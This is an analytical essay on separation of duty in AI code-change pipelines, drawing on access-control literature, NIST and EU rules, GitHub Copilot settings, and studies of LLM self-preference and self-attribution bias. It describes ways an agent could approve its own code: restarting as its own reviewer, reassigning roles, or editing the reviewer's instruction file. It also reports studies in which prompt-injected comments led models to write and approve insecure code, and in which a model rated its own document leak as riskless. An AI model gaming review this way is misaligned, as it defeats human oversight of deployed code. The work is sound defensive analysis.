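Rules based on past actions need a reliable record of who did what. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, borrowed a solution from paper forms, which carry the signatures of the people who handled them. Each digital form would carry a *transaction control expression*, which lists the required steps and the role that may perform each. For a cheque voucher, the list begins as "prepare: clerk; approve: supervisor; issue: clerk".

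As the work proceeds, the system replaces each role with a name. After Tom prepares the voucher and Dick approves it, the list reads "prepare: Tom; approve: Dick; issue: clerk". All three names must be different, so the system won't let Tom issue the cheque, and another clerk, Harry, has to do it. Tom can still issue cheques for vouchers that other clerks prepared.

This is practical because a voucher goes through only a few steps. A bank account may have thousands of debits and credits, and requiring a different clerk for each would paralyse the organisation. Sandhu therefore let users change accounts only by processing vouchers, so that the system could enforce separation using each voucher's history. In the code-change pipeline, a proposed change corresponds to a voucher and the codebase to an account. The company needs a full history of each change but doesn't need a different agent for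 every edit to a file.

Some conflicts involve more than one record. Sandhu wanted to stop supervisors from approving cheques for accounts they had created. Similarly, if an agent has weakened a test that every change must pass, the company may not want it to approve a change that would have failed the old test. A rule based only on that change's history would not prevent this, because the edit to the test is recorded elsewhere.

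Role hierarchies can also let one person prepare and approve the same voucher. Sandhu wanted supervisors to be able to fill in for clerks over lunch, so the supervisor role inherits the clerk's permissions. Sandhu called such hierarchies "extremely dangerous" without dynamic separation of duty. The voucher's history prevents supervisors from approving a voucher they prepared, because it already lists their names.

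A static constraint would have to forbid one AI system from filling several oversight roles at all. Kuhn proves that mutually exclusive roles cannot inherit from each other or share a senior role, because anyone in the senior role would get the permissions of both. A system with any exclusive roles therefore cannot have a "root" role that includes all the others.

A company might recreate the supervisor problem by adding a coordinating agent to its pipeline. If the coordinator can step in whenever another agent stalls, its role will inherit the permissions to write, approve and deploy. Under strong exclusion, the company could not create that role. If permissions instead depended on the history of each change, the coordinator could fill in for any one of the agents but could not approve a change it had written.

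Sandhu would let one person take over responsibility for work another has already done, which would be risky in such a pipeline. Suppose a supervisor has prepared a voucher and no other supervisor is available to approve it. A clerk could take over responsibility for the preparation, changing only the recorded name, so that the supervisor could approve the voucher. A human clerk who agrees to this has a reason to read the voucher first. But if an agent could automatically reassign its work to another account, it could approve its own change without anyone else having read it.

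Sandhu also considered steps that a program decides by itself, such as an approval that depends on whether a supplier has delivered. Sandhu thought these steps should still be kept separate, though some people saw no point in it, and proposed separating the people who write, maintain and install the programs so that no single programmer could modify all three steps. The code-change pipeline would not meet this requirement if one engineer could edit the instructions of all three agents, even if the agents ran on different models.

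### The session gap

Simple dynamic separation has a basic weakness. The American national standard, *Role Based Access Control* (ANSI, 2004), illustrates the rule with a cashier who is also a cashier supervisor. Supervisors acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the employee must first leave the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close. According to the standard, no conflict of interest arises as long as the employee never has both roles active at once.

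Dynamic constraints, which apply within a single session, may be enough for cash drawers, but they are not enough for tasks that stay open between sessions. Li and colleagues point out that each session belongs to one user, so a task that requires several users always takes several sessions. Dynamic constraints therefore cannot control who completes such a task. A user can open a session in one role, do half the work, close the session, then open another in the excluded role and finish the job. Simon and Zurko had noticed the same problem with purchase orders, which one person could create and later approve.

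The standard describes limits on the roles that a user can activate "within or across" sessions, but its formal definition applies to each session separately, so a user with two sessions open at once, one in each role, would satisfy it. Ahn and Sandhu separate the two readings and define a user-based version that counts the active roles in all of a user's current sessions. This version covers simultaneous sessions but still allows a user to switch roles between sessions.

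A rule about conflicting roles cannot separate two tasks that belong to the same role. *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, by Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri, describes a tax refund in which one clerk prepares the cheque and a different clerk issues it. A clerk who did both would have used only the clerk role, so the rule would not detect a conflict. The system has to record who prepared each cheque so that it can prevent the same clerk from issuing it.

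Li and colleagues conclude that session-level exclusion does not enforce separation of duty. They see it as an application of *least privilege*, the principle that a user or program should have only the permissions it needs for its current task. It is still useful for that purpose, because an agent hijacked by a hidden instruction during a review cannot rewrite the code in the same session.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) criticises access controls that judge each of an AI agent's requests in isolation. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential document and to send messages outside the company, but it should not send those messages after reading the document. The paper proposes taking the agent's earlier actions in the session into account. To enforce separation of duty, the system would also have to keep a record of those actions after the session ends. *AuthorityLens* (2026), which examines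 who holds authority in agent systems, also notes that separation may depend on execution history.

### The revocation gap

Strong exclusion closes the session gap, because a user who can never hold both roles at once cannot switch between them. But it can still fail if an administrator changes a user's role while a task is open. In Li and colleagues' example, Bob places an order, and an administrator then replaces his permission to order with permission to authorise payments. Bob can now authorise payment for the order he placed, and every check of the system's state passed because he never held both permissions at once.

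Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, explains that a static constraint on two roles also prevents a user from using both at once, since nobody can activate a role they do not hold. But the user may still have used both roles at different times. Crampton therefore distinguishes a stricter rule, under which anyone who has held one role may never hold the other.

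That lifetime ban would be a heavy burden on human staff. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, give the example of a bank teller who becomes an auditor. The bank has good reason to allow the promotion, but the new auditor should not take part in an annual audit that covers their own work as a teller. Agents have no careers to protect, so a company could permanently bar an account that has written code from reviewing.

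Li and colleagues suggest less drastic remedies, such as clearing all open tasks that involve a permission before revoking it, or keeping a history for those tasks. The company would either withdraw Bob's unpaid orders before moving him to payments or record that he is not allowed to pay for them.

In Chadwick and colleagues' design, the system records each request it grants. Each entry includes the user's identifier, active roles, action and target, the time, and the *business context*, meaning the process in which the conflict matters. For the bank, that context is one audit period across all branches. Anyone who has acted as a teller during the period cannot act as an auditor until the audit is complete, when the system deletes the records. For tax refunds, the context is a single refund, so a clerk who prepared one cheque can still issue another.

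A company has to choose the context so that the records last until the final check for which independence matters. If the code-change pipeline deletes a change's history on deployment, nothing will stop the agent that wrote the change from auditing it three months later.

Crampton was concerned that searching a long history for every request would be too slow, and proposed a blacklist for each user. When a user prepares a cheque, the system adds "issue this cheque" to that user's list of forbidden actions, and removes the entry once someone else has issued the cheque. This works well for pairs of actions. But if the rule is that nobody may perform all three steps of a task, blocking both remaining steps after the first would be too strict, and the simple blacklist doesn't show which one to block.

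### An agent restarted as its own reviewer

Both gaps can appear in the code-change pipeline without any attempt to cheat. Suppose the company replaces dev-agent and review-agent with a single account, "code-agent", which holds the proposer and reviewer roles but may not use them in the same session. The agent submits a change that resends payments after ten seconds, and its session ends. The scheduling software finds the change waiting for review and restarts the agent as its reviewer. The agent then approves its own work without breaking the session rule.

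Alternatively, the company may keep dev-agent and review-agent and use strong exclusion. When too many changes are waiting for review, a script switches dev-agent from proposer to reviewer. Dev-agent's own change is still in the queue, so dev-agent may review it next. This is Bob's case again, except that a script could reassign roles many times a day.

Third, the platform could create a new account every time it starts an agent. The table shows how the variants handle each case, assuming a separate account deploys the change.

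| Variant | Same account holds both roles, new session | Same account changes role while the change is open | New account for the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong exclusion | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Simple dynamic | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Object-based | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Operational | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| History-based, general rule | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
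| History-based, approver must differ from author | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The company should therefore use the object-based rule or require the approver to be different from the author. Either rule compares the account asking to approve the change with the accounts that have already worked on it, regardless of which roles the requesting account holds now or how many sessions it has opened since.

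The rule in *ContextNest* that separates a document's author from its publisher is of this kind. It applies even to users with the authority to review other people's work, but only in what the design calls governed mode. In ungoverned mode, one author can write and publish a document in a single step.

The company also has to decide what counts as the same item. *ContextNest*'s rule compares the approver with the author of the version up for publication. If a pipeline applied such a rule to code and recorded only the latest author, dev-agent could approve its own change after another agent corrected a spelling mistake in it. To prevent this, the history must cover every version of the change and everyone who contributed to it.

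Even a complete history cannot show whether the approver made an independent judgement. The self-approval Jing warns about would still leave two different names in the history, as the rule requires. For example, dev-agent could tell review-agent to approve the change, and review-agent could comply without reading the code.

None of the variants helps if the reviewer has a new account. Chadwick and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their system, which works only if users keep the same identifier across sessions. They mention Shibboleth, a login system that gives a user a different identifier for each session, though administrators can configure it to supply a permanent one as well. An agent platform could attach a permanent identifier to every account it creates for the same agent. The object-based rule would then treat the restarted reviewer as the author of the change, even if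 the new instance started with an empty context.

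## When do two AI agents count as two parties?

A permanent identifier would link a restarted agent to its old account, but it would not link dev-agent to review-agent, which are different agents running on the same model. To treat those two as one party, the company has to group accounts by their underlying model. In the Adage toolkit, Simon and Zurko similarly group each human user's principals, such as logins, into an *actor*. If two teams may not share members, Maria breaks the rule as soon as each team contains one of her logins.

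Administrators have to check for themselves that an actor's list of principals is complete, but they know that every actor is a person. A company with AI agents must first decide what counts as an actor, and the same pipeline can pass or fail depending on what it decides.

### Grouping accounts by model

Li and colleagues' k-out-of-n policy works on groups of accounts as well as on single accounts. The company first chooses a *unit*, such as the model, and draws up a function g that assigns each account a to the unit g(a) behind it. A unit x then holds every permission that any of its accounts holds:

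perms_g(x) = ⋃ perms(a), taken over all accounts a with g(a) = x

The policy then applies to units instead of users, so under a two-party policy (k = 2) no single unit may hold every permission. The permissions in the code-change pipeline are to propose, approve and merge.

| Grouping | Units and their permissions | Two-party policy |
|---|---|---|
| By account | dev-agent: propose; review-agent: approve; release-agent: merge | Satisfied |
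| By model | Model A: propose, approve, merge | Violated |

The accounts and their settings are identical in both rows, and only the unit differs.

Moving one agent to another model does not necessarily help. If release-agent switches to Model B, no model holds all three permissions, so the pipeline satisfies the two-party policy, but Model A still reviews its own code. If release-agent merges everything that has an approval, Model B adds no second judgement. Just as the purchasing company needed a separate rule for ordering and paying, this company needs a separate two-party policy that covers only proposing and approving.

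Some accounts use more than one model, because a supplier may send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The cautious approach is to assign such an account to every model that may handle its requests. If dev-agent may run on Model A or Model B and review-agent always runs on Model B, then Model B can both propose and approve the same change, and the pipeline fails the separate policy. A company that finds this too strict can log which model wrote each change and require a different one to review it.

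### What each unit protects against

Besides models, the company could count accounts, contexts or *prompts*, meaning the standing instructions it gives each agent. A broader unit is the *model family*, a set of models that one developer builds from a common starting point, such as a general model and a version adjusted for code. The developer that trained the models is a still broader unit. The company could also count *operators*, the people or organisations that configure and run the agents.

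For each entry in the table, the two agents differ in the unit named but share as much else as possible. "Yes" means that one agent should still be able to stop a failure that affects the other. The entries are judgements based on what the agents share.

| Unit that differs | Stolen credential | Injected instruction | Shared blind spot | Shared training fault | Dishonest operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
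| Account | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Context | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Prompt | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Weights | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Model family | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Developer | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Operator | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Separate accounts limit the damage from a theft only if the company also stores their keys separately. Simon and Zurko described an older version of this problem, in which a trojan horse (a malicious program hidden inside a useful one) runs on a bank officer's computer and could submit both authorisations that a payment needs. They proposed making the officer confirm each authorisation through a channel that the program could not use. A person would notice a request to confirm something they had never approved, but an agent following an injected instruction would probably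 confirm it.

Different contexts keep an instruction that reached only one agent from influencing the other, for example when dev-agent read the instruction on a web page while writing the code. They do not help when the instruction is inside the change itself, because review-agent has to read the change.

A different prompt can lead the same model to look for different problems. In *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production*, Sengupta, Briggs and Myshakivskyi (2026) describe a software-production system in which the same or a similar model reviews work in several roles, including security reviewer and product reviewer. They do not consider this true independence. The separate roles are meant to make the model inspect parts of the work that a single pass might neglect.

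Counting agents by their weights is awkward because any further training changes the weights. Suppose the company trains a copy of Model A on its own code to use as its reviewer. The copy has new weights, so it counts as a second unit, but it will probably keep many of Model A's blind spots and may keep any fault from the original training. Grouping by family would count the two as one unit. Grouping by developer is stricter, and the reason for it is that a developer may use the same data and methods of rewarding good answers for several families. Even models from different developers may have learned from much of the same public text.

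A dishonest operator who controls both agents could tell one to write a harmful change and the other to approve it, and only a second operator protects against this.

If each model belongs to one family and each family to one developer, a pipeline that passes the check grouped by developer also passes it grouped by family and by model, so the company can skip those two checks. This holds because merging units can only add to a unit's permissions, which never makes the policy easier to satisfy.

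Operators do not fit into this order. Suppose the company writes code with Model A and buys its reviews from another firm that also rents Model A. The writer and reviewer then count as two parties if the company counts operators, but not if it counts models. If the company instead runs its own reviewer on another developer's model, the result is reversed. The company therefore has to run the check separately for each failure it wants to prevent.

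### Independence of judgement

A company that mainly wants to catch errors needs a reviewer whose judgement does not depend too much on the proposer's. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) divides this independence into four kinds, each of which a reviewer either has or lacks. It adds *information restriction*, which a company can combine with any of the four.

| Property | Definition | In the code-change pipeline |
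|---|---|---|
| Context independence | The reviewer cannot see the conversation that produced the work | Present if dev-agent's notes stay out of review-agent's context |
| Temporal independence | The reviewer makes a single pass, with no memory of earlier reviews of the same work | Lost if the same session reviews the change again after a revision |
| Structural independence | The reviewer is not subordinate to the author | Lost if dev-agent can give review-agent orders |
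| Model independence | The reviewer is a different model, typically from another developer | Absent, since both run on Model A |
| Information restriction | The reviewer sees only the work and not the request or requirements behind it | Depends on what the company gives review-agent |

Two instances of Model A can have the first three kinds of independence or none of them, so the number of instances is a poor guide to how independent the review is. Temporal independence also has a drawback. A reviewer that remembers its earlier objection can check whether dev-agent dealt with it, while a fresh one may not notice there was a problem.

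The scheme does not specify how different two models must be. Song points out that using a different model does not guarantee different training data or uncorrelated errors. The scheme also omits accounts and operators, so a reviewer could have all four kinds of independence even if one engineer controlled both agents.

Information restriction is meant to make the reviewer judge the work on its merits instead of comparing it with stated goals. However, some errors are visible only in that comparison. For example, if the company's requirements forbid making the same payment to a supplier twice, review-agent has less reason to look for double payments when it can't see those requirements.

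Sengupta and colleagues restrict information the other way round. One agent writes code from a detailed specification, which they call a contract, and another writes tests from the same contract without seeing the code. The agents have separate task queues and no shared conversation history. Sengupta and colleagues still do not consider this formal independence, because the two agents may share blind spots if their models learned from similar data or if the contract is incomplete.

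An incomplete contract caused trouble when the system built payments for a homeowners' app. The server code passed its automated tests after two rounds. Later it turned out that the final invoice did not correctly deduct deposits customers had paid outside the payment service, and that the code applied discounts wrongly. The contract had not fully covered these cases, so the code lacked the rules and the tests did not check for them.

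Running the two agents on different models might not have helped, since both would have worked from the same incomplete text. A shared specification can therefore make two accounts less independent, much as a shared model can. For the code-change pipeline, the company could ask someone who knows the bank's rules to check the task description before either agent receives it.

### Is a fresh instance a second party?

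One can reasonably argue that a fresh instance of the same model counts as a second party. Two accountants who trained at the same firm may overlook the same errors, but an auditor would still count them as two people. It is not obvious why similarity should disqualify agents when it does not disqualify people.

A fresh instance can also have its own credentials and start without the proposer's reasoning. Sengupta and colleagues argue that a verifier that did not write the code is less likely to adopt the assumptions behind it. Separate sessions of the same model can also produce different findings. When Song compared fresh sessions of one model reviewing the same work, two sessions shared, on average, only about half of their correct findings.

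The comparison with accountants is weaker than it looks, however, because each accountant could lose a career by joining in a fraud and so has a reason to refuse, while two instances of an AI system have no separate interests of this kind.

Two copies of a model are also easier to attack than two people, because an attacker can't practice on a copy of a person. An outsider who can rent the same model can test hidden instructions on it until one works reliably, then use that instruction against both the proposer and the reviewer.

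Counting each instance as a separate party would also make k, the required number of parties, almost meaningless. A company could satisfy a ten-party policy by starting ten copies of Model A, which would add no new source of judgement.

Song saw no clear sign that a fresh context changed which errors a model found. But switching to a different model reduced the overlap in errors found from about 60% to between 37% and 46%. Song treats these figures as descriptive because the comparisons changed more than one thing at a time.

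A fresh instance of the same model counts as a second party against some failures, such as a stolen key or a false note in one agent's memory, but not against a fault in the weights they share. A company could accept two instances of one model for changes to its help pages, but require models from two developers, or a person, for changes to its payment software.

### What standards and the law count

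Official rules on separation of duty mostly treat each person as one party. The US standards agency NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Under control AC-5, an organisation must identify which duties of individuals need separation and set its access permissions accordingly. In its discussion of the control, NIST describes dividing functions among "different individuals or roles".

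On a literal reading of those last two words, the code-change pipeline needs no further justification, because it divides its functions among three roles. But NIST says the purpose of AC-5 is to reduce the risk of malevolent activity without collusion, and one party filling all three roles does not need to collude. NIST also lists identity proofing, which establishes who a user really is, among the controls that enforce AC-5. Both points suggest that different people are meant to fill the roles.

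A stricter control, dual authorisation, requires two authorised individuals to approve a privileged command before it can run. Two agents would not satisfy that wording. Elsewhere in the catalogue, NIST treats software as a process acting on behalf of a user. If the company described its agents that way, it would group all three with the engineer who runs them, whichever models they use.

NIST defines independence for software in one control, AC-4(27), which covers passing incoming files through two filters so that a harmful file has to get past both. The filters count as independent if they use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. NIST's example is a pair of image filters that rely on different vendors' libraries, so two copies of one filter would not qualify. The nearest equivalent for AI reviewers would be models from different developers running separately.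 However, NIST wrote the definition for content filters and does not apply it to separation of duties.

More specific guidance may come from the *overlays* NIST is preparing, which adapt its existing controls to particular kinds of AI system. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposed use cases, and the only outline available was for predictive AI. Companies therefore have to interpret AC-5 for themselves.

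The EU's AI Act has a clearer but narrow two-person rule, which covers remote biometric identification, such as a stadium's system for matching visitors' faces to a list of banned fans. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A second AI system cannot replace either person, even if its weights differ from the first system's.

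The requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Other high-risk systems need effective human oversight but not two people. The rule is not yet in force. Another online edition of *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the category that includes biometric identification.

The law is less strict about how independent the two people are. Recital 73, in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), allows them to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. The Act therefore guarantees two accountable people without guaranteeing that they have independent sources of information. They could have the same employer, look at the same blurred photograph, and both trust the machine too much. Article 14 addresses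 the danger of overtrust separately, by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of it.

### What a code host counts

Companies that use AI to write software may first face this question when they configure their code host, the service that stores their code and manages changes to it. On GitHub, a team can require a certain number of approvals before anyone merges a *pull request* (a proposed change). As of July 2026, GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, could comment on a pull request but could not give an approval that counted toward that number.

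GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that administrators can let Copilot's approvals count towards the required number, in the same way as a teammate's. The option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain files. If someone adds to the change after Copilot has approved it, the approval lapses.

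GitHub treats the people who use Copilot more strictly. Copilot also has a coding agent, which writes changes on request. According to guidance from May 2026, a person who asks the agent for a pull request may approve it, but GitHub does not count that approval, so someone else must approve it too. In effect, GitHub treats the agent and the person who gave it the task as one party.

The two rules can conflict. In August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full automatic review to pull requests that the coding agent opens, so one product can now write a change and review it. Suppose Maria asks the coding agent to fix the payment software. Her approval does not count, but Copilot then reviews and approves the change. If that approval counts, a repository that requires one approval could accept the change even if no one but Maria has read it.

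GitHub does not say in its announcement or code review guide whether Copilot's approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change. A company should test this before relying on the option. It may also struggle to group the two agents by model, because it may not know whether they share the same weights. Users can choose a model when they ask the coding agent for revisions, but for a review they choose a level of thoroughness instead.

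The author can also influence the reviewer more directly. A repository can contain instruction files for Copilot's reviews, and Copilot reads the version in the proposed change instead of the one in the main codebase. GitHub designed it this way so that people can test new instructions before merging them. But dev-agent could add a line telling the reviewer to concentrate on spelling, and that line would apply to the review of dev-agent's own code. In Song's terms, the reviewer would lose some of its structural independence, even if its model came from a different developer. The company could use the file settings to withhold Copilot's approval from any change to the instruction files, so that a person has to approve it.

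Counting approvals also assumes that the agent cannot act without them. In GitHub Issues, where teams track bugs and tasks, people can approve or reject changes that an agent suggests, such as closing a task. GitHub (2026) describes these approvals as "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can make the change directly, without a second party.

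## Does a model judge its own work too kindly?

Even if a company counts two instances of one model as two parties, the reviewer may be too lenient on a change because it wrote the change itself, or because the change looks like something it would have written.

Researchers have measured two forms of this leniency. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over others of equal quality. Suppose review-agent, which runs on Model A, repeatedly chooses between two equally good fixes for the payment software, one from Model A and one from Model B. It shows self-preference if it picks Model A's fix more than half the time. *Self-attribution bias* is a model's tendency to rate the same action as safer or more correct when the action appears as the model's own earlier turn. In this case, review-agent rates a single fix, and its rating depends on where the fix appears in the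 conversation.

Self-attribution bias is the more direct concern for the code-change pipeline, where the reviewer approves or rejects one change at a time. It is also easier to avoid, because the company decides how to present the change to the reviewer. Self-preference can persist in a separate conversation if the reviewer favours its own style or recognises its own work.

### One action in three formats

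*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model rated how correct or risky an action was, usually on a ten-point scale, with the action presented in three formats.

| Format | What the model sees | In the code-change pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Same turn | It writes the action and rates it in a single reply | dev-agent ends its submission with a score for its own change |
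| Previous turn | The action is in its earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating | The platform asks dev-agent, in the same conversation, whether the change is ready |
| Fresh context | A new conversation in which the user's message contains the action | review-agent receives the change in a new session |

The researchers also varied where the action came from. In *on-policy* tests, the model rated something it had just generated, while in *off-policy* tests it rated a fixed example from another model or a person. For the previous-turn format, they inserted the fixed example into the conversation as if the model had written it.

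Khullar and colleagues ran one set of experiments on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with automated tests. They chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong solutions would be common. Each model wrote a patch (a code change) and rated its correctness, and the automated tests showed whether it worked.

The researchers used *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

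The model's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore misjudged about one, eight and 11 pairs in 100, respectively.

The ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing patches, which made the two groups harder to tell apart and lowered AUROC. If the model had added a point to every rating, AUROC would not have changed, because the patches would have stayed in the same order. A company could correct for that kind of increase by requiring a higher score.

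### Approving insecure code

In a second set of tests, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code that looked like notes from its maintainers, a technique called *prompt injection*. The comments encouraged insecure practices, such as building database commands in a way that lets an attacker alter them. The researchers kept only the cases where the model had followed the planted comment and written vulnerable code, then asked whether the patch should be approved.

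In one of these settings, where an injection had already worked, self-attribution bias made the model five times more likely to approve the patch. The code-change pipeline faces the same attack when an outsider hides a sentence in a code comment. The fivefold increase does not measure how often a self-reviewer approves bad code in ordinary use.

In a simulated office where an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

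Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of its own code. Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias, though it did in some cases. They suggest that in those cases the long reasoning may have made the earlier action look less like the model's own.

The bias appeared in every model, though not in every combination of model and task. The experiments used short exchanges and models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show how large the effect is in current agents that work for hours. Khullar and colleagues also left out some cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action.

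They compare the result to collusion. A model trying to deceive its operators might deliberately let a copy's harmful action pass. These models were very unlikely to be doing that, but the effect on the review was similar. A company therefore can't rule out this kind of failure by showing that its model has no hidden aims.

### Why fixed test examples overrate a self-reviewer

A company would normally test a reviewer model on a stored set of good and bad changes before relying on it. This is convenient because the company already knows the right answers and can reuse the set for every new model. But the reviewer usually didn't write those changes, and self-attribution bias is often much weaker when a model judges work that isn't its own.

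Khullar and colleagues show how misleading such a test can be. According to their chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches in the on-policy condition, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the off-policy condition. Off-policy, the previous-turn and same-turn formats both scored 0.99, as good as a fresh context. A developer who saw only those scores would have no reason to avoid asking for a review in the same conversation.

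The company might also choose the wrong pass mark. Suppose, using invented figures, that it merges any change rated 7 or higher because most bad changes in its stored set were rated about 4. If dev-agent rates its own bad changes about 7, the company will merge many of them even though the test went well.

In a better test, dev-agent would write new changes, and the company would run them to establish which ones work. The company would then ask dev-agent to rate the changes in the format that the pipeline will use. It could also ask for the same ratings in a fresh context and compare the two sets. This takes more work than reusing stored examples, and the company has to repeat the test when it changes the model.

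Tests with fixed examples can still detect the bias. Khullar and colleagues also used 200 prepared scenarios in which an agent handled phishing emails, malware warnings and similar problems. None of the models had generated the agent's actions, but their ratings changed when the actions were presented as their own. A positive result from a fixed test is therefore useful evidence of the bias, though a negative result is only weak evidence against it.

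Asking for a review in the same conversation is easy for developers to set up, and it saves money because the system can reuse the computation it has already done on the earlier text. If a platform does this under a second account name, the log will show a proposer and a reviewer, but the review will be in the previous-turn format.

### Bias or better answers?

The evidence on self-preference is harder to interpret, because a model may prefer its own answers when they are better. A strong model that compares its answers with a weak model's should usually prefer its own.

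Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two explanations with a simple formula. The probability that a judge prefers its own answer is

σ(δ + b)

where δ is how much better its answer really is, b is its bias towards itself, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A raw win rate mixes δ and b. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract σ(δ), the win rate that an unbiased judge would give, which they estimate from the combined votes of three other strong models.

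In one contest between Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, Qwen rated its own answers lower than the three outside judges did. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the outside judges gave them 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' verdicts alone would have suggested self-preference by Qwen. The outside judges are only an approximation of the truth. On 100 comparisons that people also judged, they agreed with the people 74% of the time.

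By this measure, small models were the most biased. The smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters (weights), gave itself a win rate 41.7 percentage points higher than the outside judges did. The difference was 2.1 points for the version with 14 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models make fairer judges.

A judge that cannot tell good answers from bad would produce the same pattern. If it picks the winner of each two-way contest at random, it votes for itself half the time. If its answers deserve to win only one contest in ten, it will appear to have a bias of 40 percentage points, even though it ignores who wrote each answer.

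### A control for wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer was wrong, or worse than a rival's, and measure how likely the judge is to vote for its own answer anyway. They then replace it with an answer from a third model that also lost to the same rival. In symbols, the self-preference on question x is

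Δs(x) = s(x, own answer, rival) − s(x, third model's answer, rival)

where s is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers. If the judge is merely confused by a hard question, it should be about as likely to vote for either losing answer, and the difference should be close to zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 comparisons from reproductions of four earlier studies, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The control reversed the ranking for the Qwen2.5 models on general instructions.

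| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Probability of voting for its own inferior answer | Excess over its vote for another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model chose almost at random. The larger models voted for their own inferior answers less often, but when they did, the fact that they had written those answers seems to have mattered more.

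The paper's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure, 89.6%, differently. The abstract implies that the findings that survive the control account for 89.6% of self-preference, while the introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. The results table supports the introduction. Across 50 combinations of judge and task, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%, leaving about a tenth. That average excludes four combinations involving news summaries. With them, the reduction would be about 93.5%.

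The remaining tenth varies between judges. Some favoured the third model's losing answer over their own, which pulls the average down. Others kept a substantial bias. On multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 percentage points of that remained after the control. Of the 54 combinations, 28 still showed statistically significant self-preference.

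The control has its own weaknesses. One wrong answer can be easier to recognise as wrong than another. On the more subjective tasks, other language models decided which answer was worse. Roytburg and colleagues also tried using only the third model's answers that made the same mistake as the judge's, and got broadly similar results.

The part that disappears also matters for separation of duty. A reviewer that approves a bad change because it misses the flaw does as much damage as one that favours its own work. When the proposer and reviewer run on the same model, every bad change is one that the model has already got wrong. The reviewer therefore has to judge the hard cases, where its judgement is least reliable. Hiding the author's name will not help with this, but using a different model as the reviewer might, if it makes different mistakes.

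### Self-preference with a checklist

Most of these experiments made a judge choose between two answers, but a code reviewer more often checks requirements one at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied a method closer to code review in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They gave 12 models *rubrics*, which are lists of criteria that an answer either meets or fails.

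One study counted how often a judge marked criteria as met when the answer had definitely failed them. The study then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its error rate on answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

One of their tests used LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. For each criterion, the judges had to predict whether the code passed a particular automated test. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, compared with 6 for gpt-oss-120b, also from OpenAI, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest Qwen model's ratio was 0.8, not clearly different from 1.

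GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 and still usually judge its own code correctly. Its verdicts were correct 97% of the time overall. A hypothetical model that wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failures and 10% of its own would also have a ratio of 20.

GPT-5 is also good at programming, so its mistakes may be hard for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code that was about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio fell to between 7 and 15 in most groups and to zero in the easiest group. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was close to 1 on the hardest code, which suggests that difficulty explained much more of its apparent bias there.

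On a simpler test, where the criteria were instructions such as avoiding commas, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were not significantly different from 1. The bias was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly. It therefore seems safer to ask a reviewer whether a change meets each requirement than to ask it to choose between its own version and someone else's.

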